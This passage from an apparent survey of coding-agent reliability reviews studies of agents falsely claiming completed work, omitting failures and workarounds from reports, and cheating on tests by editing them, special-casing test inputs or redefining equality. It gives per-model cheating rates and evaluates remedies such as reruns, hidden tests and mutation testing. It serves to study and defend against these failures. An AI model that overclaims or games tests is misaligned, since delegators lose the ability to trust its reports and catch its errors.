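| Smyth and colleagues | False claims or silence about untouched files | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Failure to report an unreadable file | Impossible reading tasks | 62.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | Work reports | 37.2% |
| Advani | A claim of a completed action | Failed customer-service runs | 35.6% |
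| Zhang | Any overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reporting that led the user to object | Breakdowns between users and agents | 22.6% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

Much of the variation in these rates comes from which runs are counted. The highest rates count only runs in which the agent had already failed or left work undone. As a share of all runs, the OverclaimBench figure drops from 80.4% to 54.6%, and Advani's from 35.6% to 6.2%. If every successful customer-service run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all claims of success in that setting were false. By the same calculation, more than half of the claims of a full review on OverclaimBench were false. How far to trust a claim of success therefore depends heavily on how often agents finish that kind of task.

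The rates also depend on what each study counts as misleading and how severe a case must be. Zhang's two rates come from the same sessions but differ by a factor of 19, because most of the overselling did not meet the criteria for a severe case. OverclaimBench counts a report as misleading if it leaves out the gap, even when every sentence is true. Zhang's team found such omissions difficult to detect because a judge had to check the whole transcript, so it probably missed some.

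Studies that rely on complaints also miss every false claim that nobody noticed. Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only if the user objected in the conversation, which leaves out users who believed the report or fixed the problem without mentioning it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) has a similar limitation because it classifies failures that users described. It classifies 679 cases (10.3%) as agents misreporting their actions. In one, a user discovered only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged.

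The best estimate is that about a third of coding agents' reports on everyday work contain a false or unsupported claim, and perhaps one session in fifty contains a severe one. An agent's claim that it completed a long, tedious review deserves much less trust.

### Why agents overclaim

Several researchers suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. Smyth and colleagues and Zhang both draw on the Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, in which Ryan Greenblatt called this behavior "apparent-success-seeking". Greenblatt notes that such problems are probably more common and more visible in his work because he often gives agents difficult tasks that are hard to check.

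If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits to reading 74 of 240 proofs may score lower than one that claims to have read them all, so training would encourage the false claim. Tang and colleagues point out that honest reporting is harder to measure than whether code passes its tests, which makes it harder to reward.

Smyth and colleagues also suggest a different explanation, that the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always finished the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would show up only later, on longer tasks. Graders that inspect traces would help if the problem is that graders believe false reports, but if the training tasks were too easy, developers would need to add tasks that agents often leave unfinished. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation,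 but OpenAI has attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

Some false reports start when a tool fails without clearly signaling it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents missed 41% of faults that came without an error message, and their reports sometimes smoothed over the resulting inconsistencies. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a failure, agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the failure. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers about tenfold.

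Instructions helped less in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, where telling three models not to guess and to report any problems cut the rate of concealed failures from 64–83% to 25–50%. Strict answer formats seem to raise the rate, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer leaves no obvious room to explain that a file wouldn't open. Dropping the format requirement cut one model's rate from 87.5% to 47.5%. Neither broken tools nor strict formats can explain the OverclaimBench results, since its tools worked and agents could describe their reviews freely.

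Agents can also overclaim because they recognize something and don't check it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof, in some runs it approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form. In those runs, it also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

### What developers measure

Developers now test for some of these problems themselves and publish the results in system cards, documents about a model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic in its card for GPT-5.6. Scores on a company's own tasks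 aren't directly comparable with OverclaimBench rates, for the same reasons that the independent studies differ.

OpenAI has also tried to prevent false reports by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, with mixed results. GPT-5 always reported the problem when Guo and colleagues asked for a document that didn't exist, but it failed to mention an unreadable file in 62.5% of cases. The later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it left a feasible one unfinished.

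## What agents' reports leave out, and what longer reports add

A report with no false claims can still mislead, because the agent chooses what to include. Every report must also leave out most of what happened, or it would be as long as the trace.

### One action in eleven

For *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final messages with the tool calls in SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions. They split each message into claims and matched each claim to at most one call. Omission is the share of calls that no claim matches:

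Om(*L*, *R*) = 1 − |{*a* ∈ *L* : some claim in *R* matches *a*}| / |*L*|,

where *L* is the log of calls and *R* is the report. If an agent made 59 calls and its report matches three of them, omission is 1 − 3/59, or 94.9%.

In the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. The average was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a report that leaves out many actions is hardly a sign that something went wrong.

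The researchers' counting method makes the reports look less complete than they are. The median session had 59 calls and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one call, so a report with four claims about 59 calls can't have an omission rate below 93.2%. For example, the claim "Updated all twelve pages" would count as a reference to only one edit. The measure also compares only the last message with the log of the whole session, although the agent may have described earlier work in earlier messages.

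The same problem affects a second measure, in which a model tried to work out from the report alone how many calls of each type the agent had made. The model scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. But a reader who correctly listed four of 59 calls would score only 2 × 4/(4 + 59), or 0.13.

The study's measure of unsupported claims failed its validation check. When simple matching rules couldn't settle whether the log supported a claim, a language model judged it. A person then judged 99 of these claims without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two agreed on only 56%. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the person 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. The omission figure is safer, because a lenient judge would count too many calls as reported and make omission look lower than it is.

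### When reports follow the plan

Agents often state a plan before they act, but on average they abandoned 27.7% of the planned steps. To see whether reports describe the plan or the work done, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich converted each plan, log and report into a sequence of action types, such as reading and editing. They calculated how much of the report's sequence appears in the same order in the plan, then subtracted how much of it appears in the same order in the log.

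Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice but never runs the tests, then reports the three planned steps. The plan contains all three reported steps in order and the log contains only the first two, so the index is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive index means that the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive index, so reports don't generally follow the plan. But the index rose as execution departed from the plan (correlation 0.55), and when agents departed furthest, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the log.

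Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, any sequence found in the plan is also in the log, so the index can't be positive. The sessions where agents abandoned most of their plans are better evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich leave the cause open, and agents may simply use the plan as an outline for the report. Either way, a delegator who knows that the agent departed from its plan has extra reason to check the log.

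### Why leaving out most actions can be right

An agent may search many files to find the right one, and the delegator doesn't need a list of the wrong ones. Most steps in web runs also don't help show how the agent reached its answer.

The omission formula gives every call the same weight. If an agent made 58 searches and one deletion, a report that listed all the searches but left out the deletion would have an omission of 1.7%. A report that mentioned only the deletion would have an omission of 98.3%, yet most delegators would prefer it. It is better to judge a report by what a reader can learn from it than by how many calls it mentions.

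### The same questions, answered from longer records

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the same questions could be answered from more or less of an agent's record. Agents investigated 37 reported issues in open-source Python projects, made fixes, tested them, and assessed the remaining risks. After each of these four stages, a language model extracted facts from the full record and wrote questions about them, with reference answers. The same model then answered 4,799 questions using different versions of the record, and graded the answers with full, half or no credit. The table shows the average score, or recovery, for each version. Terminal scrollback is what the agent's program displayed on screen, with some long outputs shortened.

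| What the reader had | Average characters | Recovery | Points per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% | 9.3 |
| Summary with a fixed outline | 3,015 | 45.2% | 15.0 |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% | 7.9 |
| Terminal scrollback | 25,477 | 73.6% | 2.9 |
| Full record without reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% | 0.8 |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% | 0.6 |

Longer records contained answers to more questions, but with sharply diminishing returns. The scrollback scored 21.5 points higher than the reports, or about 1.1 points for each extra 1,000 characters. The full record scored another 19.1 points higher, but gained only about 0.13 points for each extra 1,000 characters. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, the reports take about 5 minutes to read, the scrollback 18 minutes and the full record nearly two hours, though logs are probably slower to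 read than ordinary prose.

When Xu and colleagues asked a copy of the agent the questions, it scored 93.6%. The agent could therefore supply most of the missing information on request, but a delegator has to know what to ask. The gap was similar when the work succeeded. At the final stage of the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, recovery was 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record, even though the last instruction had asked about remaining risks.

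Questions about trivial details don't explain the gap, at least judging by two models' labels. The models labelled a sample of questions by whether the answer would help someone supervise the work. For the 125 questions that both labelled useful, recovery was 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record.

Failures were the hardest facts to recover from the agent's reports. The agent scored 82 points higher on them than a reader of its reports did, compared with 33 points for decisions and 28 for risks. Some of these failures no longer mattered. In one task, the agent temporarily restored the original files for a comparison, but its command crashed before any tests ran. It then restored its fix from a backup and repeated the comparison successfully. Its reports left out the crash. A delegator usually doesn't need to know about a crash like this, but does need to know about any failure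 the agent never resolved.

### Mentioned but not explained

Two people examined 195 facts that readers had trouble recovering from the reports. One estimated that 55% of the gap came from events that the report mentioned with too little detail to answer the question, and 42% from events that it never mentioned. The other's estimates were 59% and 34%.

In one example, an agent working on Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, wrote two test scripts. One stood in for psql, a program for working with databases, and recorded the settings it received. The other ran Django's database command with and without a password. The report mentioned testing with a fake psql but didn't identify the scripts or explain what each one did. When asked for those details, a reader with the full record answered correctly three times out of three, and a reader with only the reports never did. A delegator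 might not need the scripts' names but would need to know which cases the agent had tested.

In another Django task, the reports left out a more serious problem. The agent had discovered that its fix could cause a server error on sites with certain custom user accounts. If someone changed their password and then used the site from another device, the site could fail instead of logging them out. A vague warning about custom accounts wouldn't have been enough, because the delegator needs to know which sites the error affects, what triggers it and what happens to the user before deciding whether to accept the fix.

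Xu and colleagues took 99 facts that the reports had mentioned too briefly and compared adding another mention with adding evidence from the record. The extra mention left recovery effectively unchanged (−0.2 points). Recovery was 18.9 points higher with the evidence than with the extra mention. They selected the evidence knowing the reference answers, and in 11 cases its wording closely resembled the answer's. Without those cases, the gain was still 13.8 points.

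### Better reports at the same length

Reports can become more informative without becoming longer. Xu and colleagues had a model use the full record to rewrite the agents' reports at about the same total length. Recovery rose from 67.2% to 75.5% with an ordinary rewrite. Instructions that named the kinds of facts reports tend to lack made almost no further difference, with recovery at 75.7%. The 67.2% differs from the earlier 52.0% because this separate test covered only a subset of the stages.

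The rewrites show that the original reports wasted space, but not that agents would write better ones unprompted. In another test, the researchers kept the original reports and added a summary. The last column covers only facts that a reader couldn't infer from the original reports.

| Added to the reports | Median characters added | Overall recovery | Recovery of facts that readers couldn't infer |
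|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 51.2% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary summary of progress | 1,573 | 51.8% | 3.1% |
| Summary with a fixed outline | 3,184 | 59.7% | 28.1% |
| Targeted summary, short | 1,461 | 56.4% | 11.0% |
| Targeted summary, full length | 5,694 | 68.6% | 60.2% |

The targeted summaries focused on failures, facts, progress and the state of the working environment. An ordinary summary added almost nothing, presumably because it mostly repeated the reports. A delegator who finds too little information in a report should therefore ask for particular kinds of information instead of a longer summary.

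The hotel manager's agent could have written a much better report in about the same space. It wrote, "Fixed. Guests now pay for the right number of nights, all tests pass, and existing bookings are unaffected." It could have written, "Removed the extra night and set a one-night minimum. Ran only the pricing tests, which pass. Did not check existing bookings." The second version is three words longer, but from it the manager would learn about a new pricing rule and two gaps in the checking.

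### What a report should always include

A report can leave out most of the agent's steps, but it should always include unresolved failures, workarounds, skipped checks, remaining risks and decisions the agent made for the delegator. Any of these can change whether the delegator accepts the work, and they often aren't visible in the finished product.

Agents sometimes leave failures out of their final reports even after recording them. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests how well coding agents build other agents, one agent recorded four regressions (things that got worse) during development but omitted them from its final report. Admissions of failure were much more reliable than claims of success. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion, while all nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete. A delegator with limited time should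 therefore mostly check claims of success.

Workarounds also tend to appear in the trace but not in the report. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave agents programming problems with faulty tests. The agents noted a problem with the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs, but did so in their submitted answers in only 11.8%, mostly where a message had invited them to. Agents can also disclose a workaround without making clear that it is a problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found 681 runs in which agents exploited them. In 42.7% of these runs, the agent described the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy.

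Skipped checks matter most when the report claims a result. In SWE-chat, 32% of the claims were about outcomes, such as passing tests or a working fix. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any such claim if the log contains no action that could have verified it.

An agent's decisions are easy to miss because it may have followed its instructions and produced a plausible result. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers who use agents, and all of them struggled to reconstruct what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 items instead of 2,000. Instructions can't cover every such choice, so the agent has to point out the important ones in its report.

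Choosing which decisions to report is also difficult. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions just before the user gave feedback on an important decision, then asked eight models to identify that decision. None scored higher than 0.52 out of 1, even with a tool that organised the evidence. An agent that chooses which decisions to list will probably miss some that the user would have questioned.

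Fixed headings make omissions easier to detect. If a report doesn't mention skipped checks, the delegator can't tell whether the agent ran every check or failed to report the ones it skipped. An entry such as "Skipped checks: none" is a claim the delegator can check against the trace.

### Reports that open into detail

A layered report begins with a short summary and lets the reader open each item for more detail, down to the complete trace. A delegator can spend five minutes on the summary and read the trace only where something looks important or doubtful.

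*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered display for systems in which several agents work together. The top layer shows the plans and whether they succeeded, the middle layer shows the actions in each plan, and the bottom layer contains the logs. Twelve developers each had 20 minutes to diagnose a run with a wrong result, once with this display and once with a version that showed only the logs. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the layers and 2.25 without, and their average confidence was 4.50 out of 5 with the layers and 3.42 without.

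The researchers had no definitive list of the failures, so nobody knows how many of the extra reports were correct. Developers also agreed more when they used the layers. With the layers, 58% of the failures reported in a case were found by all three people who examined it, compared with 20% with logs alone. They may have agreed because the failures were real, but the display also marks actions as failed, which would lead everyone to the same actions.

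Atlas arranges a research agent's decisions as a branching tree. It shows the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and links each step to the papers and experiments it used or produced. Suh and colleagues had fourteen researchers review one long run in Atlas and another in an ordinary workspace with a chat log. The log also contained the rejected directions, but participants had trouble finding them. Their median rating for how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace. The information was equally complete in both, so the difference in ratings came from the layout. The study measured participants' impressions, not how many bad decisions they caught.

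Layers, like links, don't help if the summary leaves something out entirely. Software can partly solve this by compiling some items from the trace, such as failed commands and deleted files. Decisions and risks are harder to compile because identifying them requires judgment.

### Model readers and human readers

The main limit of these measurements is that the readers were language models. A model can read 167,000 characters without getting tired or skipping a page, so a busy delegator would probably recover well below the 92.7% that models recovered from the full record. But people may do better than a model in some ways. An experienced developer, for example, might suspect a problem that the report doesn't mention and ask the agent about it.

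The questions also gave the readers a hint. A reader who is asked why a server error could affect more sites than expected already knows that such an error is a risk. A delegator has no list of questions and has to notice unprompted that something is missing. The scores for the longer records therefore measure how well readers can find an answer once they know the question.

The measurements also depend on the models and tasks. Xu and colleagues used the same model to write, answer and grade the questions. When they repeated the whole process with a DeepSeek model, the gap between the reports and the full record was 39.8 points instead of 40.7. The 37 tasks were not a random sample and included relatively few difficult ones. In a larger set of 76 tasks, the gap was 43.8 points.

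Recovering a missing fact also may not lead to a better decision. Xu and colleagues had a model act as a supervisor and write the agent's next instruction. Giving it a fact missing from the reports changed the instruction about 19 points more often than reminding it of something already in them. But only one of the seven instructions the researchers inspected explicitly addressed the new fact.

Researchers can give people similar questions. *AgentGUI* (2026) had eight participants answer questions about agents' runs using two different displays, and found no sign that they gave up accuracy for speed. But a longer explanation can make people trust a result more without helping them find errors, much as the display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues raised confidence more than accuracy. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), biologists rated how much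 the agent's plain-language explanations and code increased their trust. The explanations averaged 3.90 and the code 3.62, although not everyone rated both.

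## What passing tests show about agent-written code

A software test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Coding agents routinely offer passing tests as evidence. When Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, had four agents extend small web applications, they claimed that tests passed in 440 of 504 steps. A delegator who reads such a claim wants to conclude that the code works, which follows only if all of these are true:

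1. The tests ran.
2. They ran on the version of the code that the agent handed over.
3. They ran in conditions like those in which people will use the code.
4. The agent didn't weaken the tests or write code that merely gets past them.
5. The tests cover the behavior that matters, and expect the right results.

### Where the inference breaks

A test run can look successful without running any tests. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied agents whose instructions named a test folder that had since moved. The test program found nothing to run, but the agents had sent its output through `tail`, which shows only the last few lines, so the success status the system reported was `tail`'s. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated instruction, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The agents generally recovered within a few calls,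 and nearly all the fixes were correct, but the success status alone would have been misleading.

An agent's own edit can also keep the tests from starting. Gao describes an agent that broke a Django function the test runner needs. Neither of the two requested sets of tests produced a result, yet the agent claimed a fix. When Gao restored the original function just long enough for the runner to start, both sets ran and failed.

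Passing tests on an earlier version of the code don't show that the final version works, just as the health check that an agent ran on the old copy of a live service didn't show that the new copy worked. Gao therefore counts a repair as supported only if the latest passing results carry a fingerprint of the final source code and the tests pass again after the agent has stopped.

Tests can pass on the agent's machine and fail elsewhere. *Beyond Test Presence*, a 2026 comparison of agent-written and human-written tests across more than 200,000 files, found that the agents' tests were more likely to give different results from run to run. Typical causes were uncontrolled random numbers and mistakes in handling files.

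It is harder to tell whether an agent has weakened the tests, because legitimate work changes them too. Dhuri's agents edited test files in 445 of the 504 steps, which was expected because the tasks asked for new tests. A narrower screen found 45 suspicious steps, in which the agents had removed a total of 101 lines that state an expected result. None of those steps produced code that passed the agent's version of the tests but failed the original ones. A delegator should therefore check the diff for removed expectations and skipped tests, and not worry merely because a test file changed.

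Even an unmodified official test can miss the behavior that matters. In another Django task that Gao examined, the command to flush output (send waiting text on immediately) had no effect. One model made the program flush after every write but left the command itself broken. The change still passed the official test, which wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text, and checked only that a flush had happened at some point. The change also made the program crash on outputs that can't flush, which had worked before.

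Old tests can also keep passing after they stop matching what the program should do. In a case from *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), agents ran the tests to find outdated ones and repaired those that failed. None of them updated a test that was outdated but still passed.

### When the test repeats the bug

Suppose rooms cost $100 a night and the hotel manager asks for a 10% discount on stays of seven nights or more. The agent misreads this as more than seven nights, writes the code accordingly, and then writes three tests.

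| Nights | Correct price | Price the code charges | Price the agent's test expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| 7 | $630 | $700 | $700 |
| 8 | $720 | $720 | $720 |

All three tests pass, and the agent tested the seven-night stay, where the bug is. The agent can truthfully report that every test passes, even though guests who stay exactly a week pay $70 too much.

Dhuri found a real case of this kind. Some agents worked with a one-page file of rules. One rule was to require an idempotency key, a code that lets the server recognize a repeated request, for requests that a user might send twice. Codex applied the rule to parts of the applications where the task didn't specify it. Codex's own tests passed, but Dhuri's hidden tests never sent a key, so the applications rejected their requests. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported the task complete although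 fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its average score on the hidden tests at the end of the tasks was 67.7% with the file and 99.0% without it.

Codex and Claude Code, the two agents whose test commands Dhuri could read, both ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. The 11 failures came from only four applications, because later steps carried over the first mistake, and Dhuri accepts that the file's wording could support Codex's reading. At least one of the messages also stated that the application now required a key. A delegator who knew what the application was for could have caught the problem from that statement, but not from "All 17 tests pass".

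Agents may be especially likely to repeat a bug in their tests if they write the tests while looking at the faulty code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites evidence that models write tests that are less accurate and worse at detecting bugs when their prompt contains incorrect code. Choosing better inputs doesn't solve this, because a test also needs the right expected answer. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), tests of model-written code detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the researchers supplied inputs that trigger the faults and a written description of the correct behavior. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may also change correct code to satisfy a test with a wrong expected answer.

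### What project maintainers thought of code that passed

In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would accept code that passes a benchmark's tests. Maintainers are the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, of which 265 had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

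Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have merged only about half of the AI-written pull requests that passed the tests.

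The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting them. Some didn't fix the issue, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons mean that code behaved wrongly despite passing the tests, so the result doesn't show that half of the passing code didn't work. But the maintainers weren't only objecting to minor details. METR found a similar gap when it counted a pull request as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being ready.

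METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after feedback. It doesn't claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The maintainers also didn't have the projects' usual automatic checks, although METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made things easier for the agents.

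Mehtiyev and colleagues cite two studies of fixes that had passed tests. In one, 29.6% of the passing SWE-bench fixes behaved differently from the developers' own fixes. In the other, stronger tests rejected about one in five of the passing fixes by top agents. The second figure is better evidence of faults, because different behavior isn't always wrong.

Benchmark tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Software flagged suspicious tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests fail correct solutions because they require details that the instructions never mention, and others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. Weak tests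 were the engineers' most common choice of main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for OpenAI's automated review. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro.

### Agents that get around the tests

An agent can make tests pass by changing the tests, or by writing code that works only for them. To measure this, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (*ImpossibleBench*, 2025) altered benchmark tests to contradict the written task, for instance by expecting 3 where the correct answer was 2. They told the agents to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

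GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but on only 2.9% of similar tasks based on short programming exercises. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as writing code that checked for the exact test input, or redefining "equals" so that every comparison returned true. A delegator who looks only for edited test files would miss both of these methods.

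Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still use the other tricks. On tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could stop and ask for a person, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Instructions can also encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents using six newer models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated before seeing any other agent's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A delegator who leaves code that cheats in a shared project may therefore get more of it.

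More current rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others reported in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
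|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also cover more than test tampering. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was using. The rates can't show how much models have improved since *ImpossibleBench*, because its tasks had no honest way to pass. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough that a delegator should know which model wrote the code before deciding how closely to inspect the tests.

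Users can't report test tampering or false claims that they don't notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, and a language model labelled only 45 of them (1.2%) as test tampering.

In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, basic hardening of the agents' working environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without making agents less successful at their tasks. That implies the cheating rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

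### What makes test evidence stronger

The most useful precaution is to have a separate system rerun the tests on a clean copy of the final code, using the original test files. This shows whether the tests ran, which version they ran on, and whether the result depended on the agent's machine or its changes to the old tests. It would not catch the hotel's discount bug, because the agent's new tests would pass again with the same wrong price.

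A separate checker can do more than repeat the agent's tests. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) instructs a model to use the finished product, accept a requirement as met only if something it ran demonstrates this, and consider whether it has repeated the agent's mistake. If the checker booked a seven-night stay and compared the price with the manager's request, it would find the bug, unless it misread the request as the agent did.

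Delegators should also ask for the test program's raw output, preferably as captured by the harness, because agents sometimes paste invented output into their reports. "All tests pass" could describe 400 tests, the 12 pricing tests or none at all. The raw output normally shows how many tests ran and how many failed or were skipped. In the runs with the outdated test folder, it showed that no tests had run even though the command returned a success status.

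#### Tests that fail first

When an agent fixes a bug, a good test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. Otherwise, it might pass no matter what the code does. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) calls a test vacuous if it still passes after someone replaces the code with a stub, a stand-in that does no real work.

Models often fail to write tests that meet this standard. *REAgent* (2026) checked model-written tests against the developers' fixes. A test meant to reproduce the bug had to fail on the original code and pass after the fix, and tests of existing behavior had to pass both before and after the fix. On average, only 13% of the tests were correct when models were given a simple request. The averages ranged from 23% to 46% with a more elaborate method that repeatedly revised its work, and more rounds of revision produced more correct tests.

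Even a test that fails before the fix may not show that the fix works. *Active-SWE* (2026) points out that such tests may cover only some of the bugs an agent claims to have found. The Django flush test failed on the original code and passed on both the faulty fix and a correct one, so it couldn't tell them apart. The hotel's eight-night test would also have failed before the agent added the discount and passed afterwards.

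#### Hidden tests

An agent can't tailor its code to tests it never sees, and tests that someone else wrote are less likely to be based on the same misunderstanding. If the manager had written down that seven nights should cost $630, a hidden test of that price would have failed immediately. But hidden tests are only as good as their writer's understanding of the task, as Codex's dispute with Dhuri's tests and the broken SWE-Bench Pro tasks show.

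Hidden tests may add little if the aim is only to detect cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was very good at spotting unambiguous cheating on programming exercises, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally. On the more complex *ImpossibleBench* tasks, however, model judges detected only 42 to 65% of the cheating.

#### Planting bugs

Mutation testing measures how sensitive tests are to errors. Software makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as replacing "equals" with "does not equal". Each changed copy is a mutant, and the tests kill it if at least one of them fails. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) defines the mutation score as

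killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can detect it. These mutants are hard to identify automatically, and counting them makes good tests look worse than they are.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted 1,962 such bugs in code that agents had changed for 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents' own tests caught 68.1% of them, and the benchmark's hidden tests caught 77.1%. Existing tests in the files the agents had edited caught only 45.6%, so the agents' tests were worth having. Agents do much worse when they have to write a whole test suite from a description of a program. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), one model scored 25.5% with a detailed specification but only 4.0% with the developers' often incomplete documentation. Scores stayed low even when agents could run a correct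 version of the program.

Delegators can use the same idea on a small scale by putting an old bug back and checking that a test fails. The operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* did this for particular failures and said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends it especially when one agent writes both the code and its tests.

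Mutation testing can't show that a test's expected results are right. If a mutation changed the hotel's code from "more than seven nights" to "seven nights or more", the price of a seven-night stay would drop to $630. The agent's test checks for $700, so it would fail and be counted as killing the mutant, even though the mutated code does what the manager asked for.

A pass should add less confidence when the agent's tests may repeat its misreading of the request. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong, correct code always passes, and the agent's tests catch 68% of the errors, as they did with planted bugs. About 86 tasks would pass, and 6 of them (7%) would be wrong, compared with 20% before testing. But if half of the 20 errors came from misreading the request, and the tests repeated every misreading, about 93 tasks would pass and 13 of them (14%) would be wrong. A delegator could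 reduce the number of wrong tasks that pass by writing down a few expected results before the agent starts.

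## Agent-written pull requests in public repositories

When an agent finishes a change to a shared project, it usually submits a pull request. Suppose the hotel's agent submits its discount with the mistake at seven nights still in it. The reviewer receives a description, one or more commits, a diff and the results of automatic checks.

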